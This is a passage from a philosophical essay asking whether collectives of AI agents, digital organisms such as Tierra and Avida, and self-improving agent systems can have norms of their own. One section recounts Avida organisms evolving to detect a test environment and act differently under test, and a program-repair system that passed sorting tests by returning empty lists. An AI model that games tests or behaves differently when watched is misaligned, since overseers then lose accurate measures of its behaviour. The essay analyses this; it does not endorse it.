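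That last condition depends on what people do after the fleet stops. If the operator deletes the files or nobody will pay to run them, the fleet has to cover its own costs to continue. If the operator restores it every time, its continuation no longer depends on its earnings, and version B differs from version A only in when the operator pays. For a fleet that loses $100 a day, restarting it with $12,000 every 120 days costs the operator the same on average as covering the losses as they arise.

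## Checking the tests against digital organisms

Unlike the agents in version B, *digital organisms* make one another. These programs, which researchers have studied since the early 1990s, copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time, so some kinds spread while others die out. They are the closest precedent for norms arising in software. They are also easy to inspect, because the experimenter can read every instruction and rerun the whole history with one rule changed.

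### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a simulated computer called Tierra, in which processor time serves as energy and memory as space. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, gave Tierra its own machine code mainly because programs written in it could not escape as viruses, and because almost any random change to a program in real machine code stops it from working.

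A run starts with a single program, the *ancestor*, in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The ancestor is 80 instructions long and works as follows:

1. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and works out its length from their positions.
2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It divides, which gives the copy a processor of its own, and goes back to step 2.

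A mechanism called the *slicer* gives each program a turn at the processor. Ray could choose how the length of a turn depended on the length of the program. Equal turns favour short programs, which need less time to make a copy, while turns proportional to program length favour neither short nor long programs.

When the memory is about 80% full, with some 375 programs in it, the *reaper* starts to remove them. New programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper always takes the one at the top. A program moves up a place when it makes an error and can move down by correctly executing either of two difficult instructions. Faulty programs therefore tend to be removed early, but the risk also rises with age. The reaper takes away a program's processor and its claim to its memory, but the program's instructions stay there until something writes over them.

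Tierra also mutates programs by flipping bits at random. It flips about one bit for every 10,000 instructions the programs execute, and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions they copy.

One flipped bit could make a pattern in the middle of the ancestor look like the pattern at its end. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, leaving out its copying routine. Its offspring could not reproduce alone. But Tierra lets programs read and run one another's code, although they cannot write over it, so the short program could use a neighbour's copying routine. It had become a parasite. Other strategies followed:

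| Length in instructions | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 45 | Uses a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | Resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | Gets round that resistance |
| 80 | Takes over a parasite's processor and makes it copy the new program instead |
| 61 | Copies itself only when a similar program is next to it |
| 27 | Sits between two such neighbours and takes over a processor as it passes from one to the other |

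The 80-instruction program in the table, a *hyper-parasite*, differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left communities of close relatives. The cooperating 61-instruction programs spread in these communities until the 27-instruction cheaters invaded.

Ray originally wrote the ancestor to help debug the simulator, and he gave it only the ability to copy itself. He concluded that the creatures "invent their own fitness functions", since much of what helped a program spread depended on the programs around it rather than a score he had set.

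### Avida

In Avida, a later system, the experimenters do set scores. Its organisms copy themselves, as Tierra's do, but they also get extra processor time for performing operations the experimenters chose.

Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, call adaptation *extrinsic* when somebody has specified its goal and *intrinsic* when nobody has. Tierra is fairly close to the intrinsic kind. Avida mixes the two, because nobody tells the organisms how to copy themselves, but somebody has listed the operations worth performing. (Intrinsic adaptation is not the same thing as an intrinsic norm. A population can adapt without a specified goal even if nothing is at stake for its members.)

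Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to study how mutation and selection could build a complex ability. Each population began as 3,600 identical organisms on a grid. The organisms were 50 instructions long and could copy themselves but not perform logic. The researchers rewarded nine logical operations on 32-bit strings. The hardest, EQU, marks the positions where two strings agree. Only one instruction performed logic, and an organism had to use it at least five times, in combination with others, to produce EQU.

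Each reward multiplied an organism's processor time, by 2 for the easiest operations and by 32 for EQU. An organism could earn each reward only once in its life. The rewards compounded, so an organism that performed all nine operations received about 33 million times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none.

| Operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
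|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row did not evolve EQU, even though they produced more variants on average than those in the first row (21.5 million against 12.2 million). EQU evolved only where simpler operations were also rewarded, because it arose from parts that had already been useful for something else.

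The researchers set the reward for EQU but not how to reach it. In the population they followed most closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps of genetic change. The step just before it had disabled a simpler operation and cut the organism's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared.

They also calculated that without the reward for EQU, the mutation that produced it would have been harmful in 20 of the 23 populations, usually because it damaged other abilities. So in most cases EQU was an advantage only because the experimenters rewarded it. This alone does not make the norm the experimenters' own, since a biologist can also create a bacterium's need for an amino acid. The more important difference is that the bacterium dies without the amino acid, whereas an Avida organism without EQU only reproduces more slowly.

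EQU helped an organism to leave descendants, but it did not help that organism survive, even by speeding up reproduction. In this experiment, organisms died only when a newborn took their place, and each newborn went at random to one of the eight neighbouring cells or to its parent's own cell. If all nine cells were equally likely, every birth had a one-in-nine chance of killing the parent.

### Organisms that behaved differently under test

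*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an experiment in which Charles Ofria, one of Lenski's co-authors, tried to stop Avida organisms from evolving faster replication. He wanted to study how they evolve to withstand mutations, without faster replication confusing the results. After each mutation, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

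Replication rates stayed level at first but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. These organisms passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population.

Ofria next gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. Organisms then evolved that performed the operations that made them faster only some of the time. An organism that performed an operation half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow in the test, and could still benefit from the operation afterwards. Ofria finally stopped the increase by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

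The organisms frustrated Ofria's purpose but complied with the rule he had written, which deleted mutants for replicating quickly in the test, not elsewhere. Their behavior therefore doesn't show that they had a norm opposed to his. The collection presents this as a common pattern, in which evolution satisfies the letter of a rule but not its spirit. In another of its examples, an evolutionary program for repairing software changed a faulty sorting program so that it always returned an empty list. The tests accepted the list as correctly sorted, but few people would say that the sorting program had an interest in avoiding work.

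If Ofria's organisms had a stake in passing the test, it was because the system deleted those that failed. They would have had the same stake if Ofria had wanted them to pass, so their conflict with him does not make the norm theirs.

The case is more interesting as evidence of self-regulation. In the first trick, organisms detected a sign of danger and responded in time, which is close to adaptivity. However, nothing in the account suggests that they distinguished dangerous tests from harmless ones. A mutant no faster than its parent was safe, but it may well have stopped replicating too. The second trick required no detection, since performing an operation at random works even if the organism can't tell whether a test is under way.

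### Replicators that arose from random code

In Tierra and Avida, a person wrote the first organism. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues instead started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. Their programming language had 10 instructions, so most of the 256 possible byte values did nothing. In each round, the simulation joined strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could rewrite itself, and then split the pairs. The simulation never scored, added or removed a string.

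Programs that copied themselves took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Takeovers happened in only three of 1,000 separate 128-round runs, so these programs were rarely present from the start. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off random mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

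Two members of the team have since helped to correct this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested programs for the ability to copy themselves instead of waiting for a takeover. On average, the interacting strings produced their first replicator after about 5 million tested programs, compared with about 29 million for completely random strings. But when each byte had an even chance of being an instruction, random generation took only 450,000. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, although they need it to spread. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John Koza had also found self-replicating programs by random search.

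Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. It often took over when they planted it, but none arose from random code even after billions of executions. In the runs that began with random code, people wrote neither the replicators nor a reward for replicating, but they still influenced the outcome by choosing the language.

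In the Nautilus essay *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (2024), Agüera y Arcas calls the evolved code "obviously purposive" because we can work out what it does and a mutation can break it. He compares it to a kidney, which can fail although nobody designed it. This is a good argument that code can have a function without a designer. But he also counts computers and phones as purposive because we call them buggy. Their purposes plainly come from the people who make and use them, so "purposive" in this sense covers both designer-derived and intrinsic norms.

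### Designed rules and given physics

The best argument that digital organisms have norms of their own is that nobody wrote the strategies of Tierra's parasites or their hosts, and a lineage dies out if its strategy fails. An opponent can answer that Ray wrote the slicer and the reaper, so he still defines success and failure in Tierra.

Ray said in his university's Messenger that he had predefined only the "physics and chemistry" of the creatures' universe, meaning the architecture of the computer. Real organisms don't choose their physics either. The comparison also works when a person sets the conditions. A chemist who adds an antibiotic to a flask decides which bacteria will die there, but resistance benefits the bacteria that survive. Writing a rule therefore doesn't make every norm under it the writer's.

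However, unlike the laws of physics, the rules of these simulations refer to organisms. The same physical laws govern a cell's chemistry before and after it starves, but Tierra's reaper works from a list of programs and can remove one that is still copying itself perfectly. Most programs die because of this rule and not because they have stopped working. Ray told the Messenger that the creatures would live forever without the reaper, which is slightly too strong, because random mutations would eventually disable any program.

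The simulation that started from random code has no rule about death. A replicator disappears when mutation damages it or when a program overwrites it, using the instructions that programs also use to copy themselves. This makes the simulation closer to physics, and its limits closer to what McShaffrey and colleagues call intrinsic viability.

Avida's reward table is the least like physics, since it lists particular operations and assigns a reward to each. If the experimenters remove the reward for EQU, the advantage of performing it usually disappears. Changing the slicer in Tierra can also remove the advantage of being short. But no setting in Tierra rewards resistance to parasites. Resistance helps a program only because of what other programs do, so it is the better example of a norm that the experimenter did not supply.

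The reply from physics therefore answers the objection that somebody wrote the rules, if that objection stands alone. The reply is weaker when a rule ends an organism that could otherwise have continued, because the organism's own organisation does not explain why it had to stop.

### What the single program does for itself

A second objection is that digital organisms hardly regulate themselves. Tierra's ancestor repeats the same loop whether it has just joined the reaper's queue or is about to reach the top. The hyper-parasite's defence, like a seal's blubber, works without detecting the threat. The hyper-parasite measures itself again after every copy, and this captures the processor of any parasite using its code.

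In their own simulation, Bedau and Packard placed simple "bugs" on a grid where food appeared in heaps. Each bug lost 10 units of food at every time step and 10 more for each unit of distance it moved, and it died when its internal store reached zero. Unlike an Avida organism, a bug therefore had to keep finding food to exist. But its movements depended only on the food around it, not on how much it had stored. It resembles Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell in this respect.

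The virtual machine also does much of the work that a living cell does for itself. Ray compares Tierra's memory protection to a semi-permeable membrane because it stops other programs from writing over a creature. A cell must make and keep repairing its membrane, whereas Tierra's operating system protects every program, and the slicer gives each one processor time however badly it behaves. The programs copy but do not repair themselves. This is enough to rule them out for a defender of the strict position on metabolism.

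### What the population does for itself

Copying makes a better case for the population, because its programs produce later programs, so in one sense the parts make one another. The 61-instruction programs strengthen this case, because each needs a similar neighbour to reproduce. García-Valdecasas's objection that a type cannot benefit from anything does not apply here either, since the population in one run is a particular thing that can come to an end.

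Ray reports two Tierra populations that died out after long runs in which the average program had grown about ten times longer. Copying a longer program introduces more errors, and Ray suspects that hardly any of the programs could still copy themselves accurately. In one population, the last few fertile programs had only sterile offspring. He describes nothing in either population that slowed the growth in program length as the danger increased.

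Parasites and their hosts look more like a self-correcting system. When hosts become scarce, parasites can no longer find a copying routine within reach. Their failed searches count as errors, so the reaper removes them sooner, and the hosts recover. But simple rules explain the recovery, as with the flock and the hawk, and no program or group of programs responds to the danger of extinction.

An Avida population in the 2003 experiment could not die out. Organisms died only when others were born, so if every organism had become sterile, all 3,600 would have stayed on the grid for as long as the computer ran.

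The table applies the earlier tests to each system.

| System | Does failure end it? | Does it respond as its end approaches? | Do its parts make one another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Tierra program | Partly, since errors hasten its removal | No | No, but it makes copies of itself |
| Tierra population | Yes, if its programs become sterile | No | Yes, by copying |
| One Avida organism | No, only a birth does | Perhaps, in Ofria's first test | No, but it makes copies of itself |
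| Avida population | No | No | Yes, by copying |
| One replicator from random code | Partly, since other programs may write over it | No | No, but it makes copies of itself |
| Population of such replicators | Yes, if other code replaces it | No sign of it | Yes, by copying |

Among the systems that people seeded, a Tierra population is the strongest candidate for having an intrinsic norm. A population of replicators that arose from random code is a stronger candidate if the limit must be one that nobody wrote down. On Di Paolo's account, both could have at most an all-or-nothing norm, because neither regulates itself. But theorists who trace functions to past selection could say that resistance to parasites has a function in Tierra, even though no program detects parasites.

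A version B fleet that cuts its numbers when 60 days of money remain responds to an approaching limit, which no Tierra population does. Unlike Tierra's organisms, however, its agents do not produce one another. Version C adds reproduction, but this does not necessarily combine the two strengths. Ray argued that organisms can develop their own standards of success only if they copy themselves, because a simulator that copies them must also decide which ones to copy. Version C makes that decision with a fixed rule that ranks agents by their earnings.

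Such a rule could even damage the fleet. Suppose an agent starts taking jobs from its colleagues, which earns it an extra $4 a day but costs the others $6. The agent rises in the ranking, so version C copies it, and each copy that does the same lowers the fleet's income by $2 a day. When 20 agents do this, the fleet's daily surplus of $40 is gone. When all 40 do it, the fleet loses $40 a day and a treasury of $12,000 lasts 300 days, even though every agent copied was among the ten highest earners.

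## Tracing functions to a history of selection

The habit of taking colleagues' jobs spreads through version C because it benefits the agents that have it. Many philosophers of biology would say that such a habit can acquire a *function*, something it is supposed to do and can fail to do. They hold the *selected-effects theory*, according to which a trait's function is the effect that led selection to favour it in the past and so explains why the trait exists now. The theory does not require a metabolism, a boundary or self-regulation, so it gives a quite different account of how norms could arise in a collective of AI agents.

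### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. The noise is useful to a doctor with a stethoscope, but only pumping is the heart's function. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump.

Wright's proposal counts too many effects as functions. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, cites a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, in which a gas hose keeps leaking because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak persists because of its effect, but poisoning people is not its function.

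Ruth Millikan narrowed the idea in a 1984 book by requiring a history of copying. On her account, restated in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989), a heart has the function of pumping because it descends from earlier hearts whose pumping helped to spread the genes that build hearts. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, also identifies a trait's function with the effect for which natural selection favoured it, but defends this claim by analysing the concept of function. Millikan instead offers it as a theoretical definition, like the statement that water is H₂O, so it doesn't matter to her that William Harvey discovered what hearts do without knowing about natural selection.

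The theory's main attraction is that it allows for malfunction. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function because of what its ancestors did. Theories based only on present abilities have trouble with this case. Robert Cummins, for example, defined a part's function by what it contributes to the abilities of a larger system. On his definition, a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping, so it cannot be malfunctioning by failing to pump. His definition also arguably gives clouds the function of making rain.

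A drawback of tracing functions to a history of selection is that two identical things can differ in function. Millikan imagines molecules coming together by accident to form your exact double. The double's heart would pump, but she accepts that the heart would have no function, because the double has no ancestors. The same applies to self-copying programs that arise from random code. The first program's copying routine has no function, but the routine in its offspring does, even if the two programs are identical.

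### Derived functions

Many artifacts are new, so they have no ancestors either. Millikan gives them *derived functions*, which come from whatever produced them. For a newly invented can opener, the derivation goes like this:

1. The inventor intends to open cans. Millikan holds that an intention has a function too, which is to bring about what the person intends.
2. An intention of this kind normally works by leading the person to make a suitable tool.
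3. The tool therefore has the derived function of opening cans, even if it is so badly made that it never opens one.

Derived functions give a more exact account of designer-derived norms. When the operator of the example fleet tells an agent to write code that passes the customer's tests, the code has the derived function of passing those tests from the first day, without any selection.

An artifact can also acquire a direct function if people copy it because earlier ones worked. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, bases artifact functions on this kind of history and rejects the usual view that they depend on the maker's intentions. *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* is more cautious and argues that biological fitness has no counterpart in material culture. This objection is reasonable for artifacts such as can openers, but version C has a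 fairly clear counterpart to fitness in the number of copies the fleet makes of each agent.

### Selection without copying

Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, drops the requirement of copying. Neurons have no offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do. On Garson's theory, an activity is a trait's function if it caused the trait to leave more copies than its rivals within a population (*differential reproduction*) or to last longer than they did (*differential retention*).

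Critics replied that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, although hardness has no function. Garson answered that the rocks are not a population, because they do not affect one another's chances of lasting. But rocks in a pile do grind one another down, and in a rockfall each rock may strike many others. Garson now requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects through their use of common resources, which excludes the rocks. Requiring copying would not have solved the problem, since clay crystals can probably undergo a kind of natural selection, and nobody thinks a crystal malfunctions when it fails to split.

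Defenders of Millikan think derived functions make Garson's extension unnecessary. Brandon Conley argues that a connection in the brain can derive its function from the mechanism that produces and prunes such connections, and Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, also uses derived functions to cover new traits. The choice between the two theories matters for AI agents that a company keeps or deletes but never copies. Garson can say that the surviving agents' traits get their functions directly from what those agents did. On Millikan's theory, the functions have to come from the company's procedure for making and keeping agents, and so ultimately from the company's purposes.

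### One month in version C

For selection to give functions to the traits of AI agents, three things must be true of their population:

- The agents vary in the trait.
- Copies inherit the trait or, on Garson's theory, the agents that remain retain it.
- The trait itself causes differences in how many copies an agent leaves or how long it stays.

Suppose that 10 of the 40 agents in version C run every test twice before they hand over their code. At the end of the month, six of the ten highest earners have this habit, and so does one of the ten lowest. The fleet replaces the ten lowest earners with altered copies of the ten highest, so the number with the habit is now

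10 − 1 + 6 = 15

The habit has spread from 25% of the agents to 37.5%.

If the habit made no difference to earnings, about 2.5 agents in each group of ten would have it, and its frequency would not change on average. Six or more of the ten highest earners would have it by luck in only about one month in 135. Such a month is good evidence that the habit affects earnings if the judge picked the habit in advance. A judge who searches through several hundred habits should expect to find a few that did this well by luck.

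The calculation also assumes that all six copies keep the habit. If the monthly alterations remove it from two of them, only 13 agents have it.

A greater difficulty is that the fleet copies whole agents. Suppose the same six high earners end their messages with "Kind regards". The phrase spreads along with the double testing, although it doesn't raise earnings. To tell the two habits apart, the judge could remove only the double testing from some agents chosen at random and see whether their earnings fall. If earnings fall, the function of double testing is whatever effect had raised them, such as catching errors that the first run missed.

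The theory also requires that this effect explain why the habit is there now. The original ten agents had the habit before this round of selection, perhaps because the operator wrote it into them, but the six new agents have it because it made money for the agents they came from. After several such months, most agents with the habit would have it because of selection. An agent whose second test always crashed would then have a malfunctioning habit, while an agent that dropped "Kind regards" would not be failing at anything.

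The 40 agents also meet Garson's condition for a population, because they draw on the same treasury and compete for the same jobs. Retention alone could also favour the habit. If the fleet closed the ten lowest earners without copying any agents, 9 of the remaining 30 (30%) would have the habit.

### Spore.fun and the Darwin Gödel Machine

People have built populations of language-model agents that reproduce. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched in December 2024. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token, promotes it on the social network X and uses the proceeds to pay for computing. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a single coding agent and builds an archive of descendants, each with a modified version of its parent's code.

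| | Spore.fun | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Settings such as posting frequency and the style of prompts | The agents' tools and working methods |
| What offspring inherited | The parent's settings, with random changes | The parent's code, with a new feature |
| What led to offspring | A token valued at $500,000 | Mainly a high benchmark score, with a preference for agents that had few offspring |
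| Who decided | Developers set the threshold, and traders set the token's value | The researchers chose the benchmark and the selection procedure |
| Result | 13 offspring, but only the original agent was alive in May 2025 | The best score on one benchmark rose from 20% to 50% in 80 rounds |

*Conversable Complexity* considers it important that the selection pressure in Spore.fun comes from markets and online attention rather than preset benchmarks. But Hu and Rong's account gives little reason to credit the agents with selected functions. Every descendant had died out by May 2025, so no surviving agent had a trait because of what it did for an ancestor. It is also unclear how much the inherited settings mattered, because two offspring, Adam and Eve, attracted large sums from speculators almost as soon as their tokens went on sale, before they had done much.

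The most lifelike feature of the experiment was a defence against *snipers*, traders and bots that bought up each new token as soon as it appeared. Snipers wiped out an early generation. Later agents tested several possible launches, abandoned any that looked suspicious and announced the token's address only when the buying seemed genuine. Hu and Rong compare this to the arms races in Tierra, but Tierra's programs acquired their defences by mutation and selection, while developers wrote this one as a patch. The defence has a derived function, which comes from the developers, but its success does not show that selection produced anything.

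People also influenced the variation. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), holders of a parent's token vote on its offspring's traits. The agents Adam and Eve had identical code but different memories. When a developer proposed letting the community contribute traits to their offspring, Adam rejected the proposal and Eve welcomed it. Tong then set out different rules for their two lines of descent, so a difference that began in the agents' memories became hereditary partly because a person wrote it into the rules.

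The Darwin Gödel Machine provides better evidence. Its agents used a language model that did not change during the run, so any improvement had to come from their code. When Zhang and colleagues later ran the agents on a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the best descendant solved 59.5%. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements could not help produce further ones, and progress soon tapered off.

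Each parent examined a record of its own performance, proposed a feature and then wrote it, whereas mutations in nature arise regardless of what an organism needs. One such feature was a tool that could replace a particular piece of text in a file instead of the whole file. On Millikan's theory, such a feature can have a derived function as soon as the parent writes it, and a direct function later if descendants inherit it because it raised scores.

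Some features of the best agent may not have raised its score. Two of its ancestors scored lower than their parents, and the agent may still carry some of the changes that lowered their scores. To find out which features have selected functions, the researchers would have to remove them one at a time, as with the double testing in version C.

Newer systems change how this selection works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution using a measure of a whole *clade*, an agent and its descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, another successor, can edit its own procedure for making modifications, so less of that procedure is fixed in advance.

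### Dog breeders and operators

Breeders selected pointers for standing still and facing hidden birds because this shows hunters where to shoot. A dog might have been just as happy chasing the birds. If an operator selects AI agents, their habits might likewise serve only the operator's purposes.

Garson replies that functions do not depend on anyone's present wishes, even when minds took part in the selection. If every hunter lost interest in pointing tomorrow, the history that gave it its function would be the same. This is a good reply to the claim that pointing has no real function, but it leaves open whether the function benefits the dog. Breeders have also selected some dogs for flat faces because people find them appealing. A flat face that appeals to the dog's owner fulfils the function it was selected for, even though many of these dogs struggle to breathe as a result.

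A designer also cannot give a program its own purposes just by wanting it to have them. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a self-copying program, tested in 2022, whose makers wanted to create agents that live for themselves and are not tools for people. If they had succeeded, it would have been because of how the program worked.

Selection by a market may only partly avoid the objection. Nobody chooses which traits should spread, but in version C the selection is partly the operator's and partly the market's. The operator wrote the rule for copying high earners, and customers determine who the high earners are. Different habits would spread if the operator started ranking agents by how politely they wrote to the operator, or if customers' tastes changed while the rule stayed the same.

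Market selection favours whatever customers will pay for, which may not be good for the agents. Flower scents similarly evolved partly because bees preferred them, but they also benefit the plants, because the bees spread the pollen. The important question is whether a selected trait also helps the thing that has it, and both markets and breeders can select either kind of trait.

### When a member's function is not the group's

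In Version C, selection acts on individual agents rather than on whole fleets. Double testing and taking colleagues' jobs can both spread by raising the earnings of the agents that do them, and on the selected-effects theory both could then have functions. Double testing may help the fleet, but taking colleagues' jobs can bankrupt it. On this theory, then, selection for a norm among the members is not enough to show that the norm belongs to the group.

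Biologists know of similar conflicts between levels. Garson cites D. S. Wilson's work on water striders, insects in which selection within a group may favour sexually aggressive individuals while selection between groups works against them. A habit has a function at the level of the fleet only if fleets themselves do better or worse because of it.

Suppose ten fleets like version C compete for the same customers. Five of them credit each job to the agent that first accepted it, so agents gain nothing by taking jobs from one another. In the other five, all 40 agents have taken up the habit, and the losses eventually bankrupt those fleets. If copies of the successful fleets replace them, the crediting rule has spread from five fleets to ten, and preventing those losses is its function at the fleet level. On Garson's theory, the rule could have this function even if nobody replaced the failed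 fleets, because the fleets with the rule outlasted their competitors. He thinks some social institutions may acquire functions this way.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine does not select groups in this sense. Its measure covers a line of related agents, but those agents need not work together or share a treasury.

Butlin suggests another way for a whole system to acquire norms. He argues that learning, like natural selection, can give functions to the parts of a system, because it preserves features that have the right effects. In some cases, he argues, learning also gives the whole system a *goal*. AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, has the function of labelling them correctly, but Butlin denies that it has a goal, because in training it receives the correct label after each answer and its answers don't affect which photograph comes next.

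He contrasts it with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. Each of its moves affects what it sees next, so it has to learn which moves lead to good positions later. It estimates the value Q(s, a) of making move a in situation s, and corrects this estimate according to

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the best move there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose an agent in the example fleet learns this way and fixes a small bug for free. The immediate reward is 0, but the agent now has a grateful customer, a situation with an estimated value of 50. If γ is 0.9 and the agent had valued the free repair at 20, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 50 − 20 = 25, so the agent raises its estimate of the repair's value. Butlin counts DQN as an agent with a goal because the process that produces its moves takes their consequences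 into account.

On his 2022 account, basic language models are not agents, because they learn from existing text and their predictions don't affect what they read next. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models on longer tasks, in which early steps affect later ones. His account would seem to count those models as agents, even if they no longer learn once they are in use.

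The same account could apply to a group, although Butlin does not discuss groups. Suppose that part of the fleet sets prices for all 40 agents, records how much money is in the treasury three months later, and learns which prices leave the most. The fleet as a whole could then have a goal without competing against other fleets. Version C does not learn in this way, because it keeps or removes agents according to what each one earns.

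### Does any of it matter now?

Suppose customers start running every test twice themselves. The agents' double testing then uses the fleet's computing time without catching anything the customers would miss, so the fleet would be better off without it. Double testing could still keep its function for a while, because recent selection favoured it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a low-scoring agent stays in the archive if it can still edit code. Its low score probably means it will have fewer descendants, but does it no other harm.

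Selected-effects theorists can accept this without giving up their theory. When Garson calls functions "normative", he means only that a trait can fail to do what it is for. Butlin uses "norm" just as broadly, for any standard of success that is not arbitrary. Neither has to say that failure is bad for the system. Their standards, like intrinsic norms, do not depend on what an observer now wants. But by definition an intrinsic norm also comes from what the system needs, and a history of selection alone cannot establish that.

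The two theories answer different questions. Selection explains what a trait is for and why it is there, while present dependence explains what the system could lose. This definition therefore need not favour the enactivists from the start, and Millikan herself considers it pointless to argue about the one correct analysis of function.

They coincide when selection has favoured a trait because it keeps its bearer going, as with the heart. This could happen to fleets too. Suppose many fleets compete, and those that cut their numbers when they have 60 days of money left survive while the others go bankrupt. Cutting numbers at that point would then have a selected function, and each surviving fleet would also need it. If an operator wrote the same rule for a new fleet, the rule would have only a derived function, but that fleet would go bankrupt just as quickly if the rule failed during a long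 fall in income.

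## Comparing the collective with firms and social systems

A company has no metabolism, but it stops operating if its revenue stays too low, and companies have long cut costs to avoid bankruptcy. They are the most natural comparison for version B of the example fleet, and they provide many precedents for it if staying solvent is one of a company's own norms. The comparison fails if solvency matters only to the people in and around the company.

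### The dispute over social autopoiesis

In his preface to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), the management theorist Stafford Beer argued that any cohesive social institution is autopoietic, including firms, clinics and whole countries. He held that such an institution survives, and may change its entire appearance and apparent purpose in the process. In his view, when a government passes a law to reform an institution, the institution adapts and keeps its identity. He accepted that institutions would then count as alive, though he admitted that this sounds odd.

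Stafford Beer wrote that he had checked his claim against all of Maturana and Varela's criteria, but he did not describe the check and admitted that he had favoured the answer beforehand. Survival through change is also a weaker property than self-production.

Maturana and Varela planned to add an appendix on society to their essay but never agreed on what it should say, and Maturana gave his own view in the book's introduction. He defined a social system as a collection of living things whose interactions form the medium in which each of them keeps itself alive. A group whose formation does not involve its members' self-production is not a social system. Whitaker (1995), in *The Observer #10*, quotes Maturana as saying that a worker under capitalism is not a member of the productive society that employs him and "only works for it". Many firms may therefore not be social systems by Maturana's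 definition, even though they are made up of living people.

Varela was willing to call institutions autonomous but not autopoietic. According to Whitaker, he found it "very farfetched" to describe social interactions as producing components, and he pointed out that social systems have no spatial boundary like a cell's membrane. In his view, relations such as instructions and agreements could connect the parts of a social system, much as chemical production connects the parts of a cell. Agents that instruct one another could be connected by such relations.

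The commentary *Autopoiesis Applies to Social Systems Only* argues that all autopoiesis is social because every organism is a society of interacting components. But this makes "social" so broad that it includes a bacterium, and we would still need to know whether a firm maintains itself as a bacterium does.

### Payments that lead to payments

Niklas Luhmann's theory treats acts of communication as the components of social systems. In the economy, these acts are payments. A customer pays a bakery for bread, the bakery pays its baker, and the baker pays rent. Each payment depends on earlier ones and allows later ones, so payments produce more payments. All payments occur within the economy, but the economy also has to respond to what people need, such as bread.

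This may explain how the economy keeps going, but not how the bakery does. When the bakery pays for flour, the payment belongs to the miller's accounts as much as to the bakery's. If the bakery goes bankrupt, its customers pay another baker and the economy carries on. So even if the economy has a norm of its own, that norm is not the bakery's.

Luhmann also thought of law as a closed system, in which only law determines what is lawful, although courts take account of outside facts. A legal system has many norms, but they need not concern what the system itself needs. Similarly, a collective of AI agents could have many rules but no intrinsic norm.

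Mingers's objection to calling a group autopoietic, that it does not make its members, applies to firms too, and a firm has no membrane either. Luhmann treats payments rather than people as the components of the economy, but this does not remove the difficulty, since people still have to make the payments. In *Autopoietic Organizations and Social Systems*, Mingers explains that people are tempted to call organisations autopoietic because organisations, like organisms, keep their identity while their structure changes and their members come and go.

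The objection about members applies only partly to the example fleet. A baker exists whether or not the bakery pays wages, but the fleet's agents run only while somebody pays for their computing. In version B, the fleet pays for it with money the agents earn, so the agents' work keeps them running. But the fleet does not make the agents' files, so Mingers could still deny that it produces its own components.

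### A bakery that runs short of money

Radosavljevic, in *Autopoiesis vs social autopoiesis*, argues that firms pass a six-point test for autopoiesis if we treat their components as the parts of employees' communication that belong to the firm, rather than as whole employees. For example, a bakery would include a night baker's instructions to the morning shift but not the baker's conversations at home. The firm then exists in a "communicative space".

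*Social Autopoiesis?* (2014) uses the same six rules but sets a stricter standard of evidence. It calls for close observation of how the components produce themselves, where they are and when they interact. This is sensible because a theorist who is free to choose both the components and the space can make almost any lasting group satisfy the rules.

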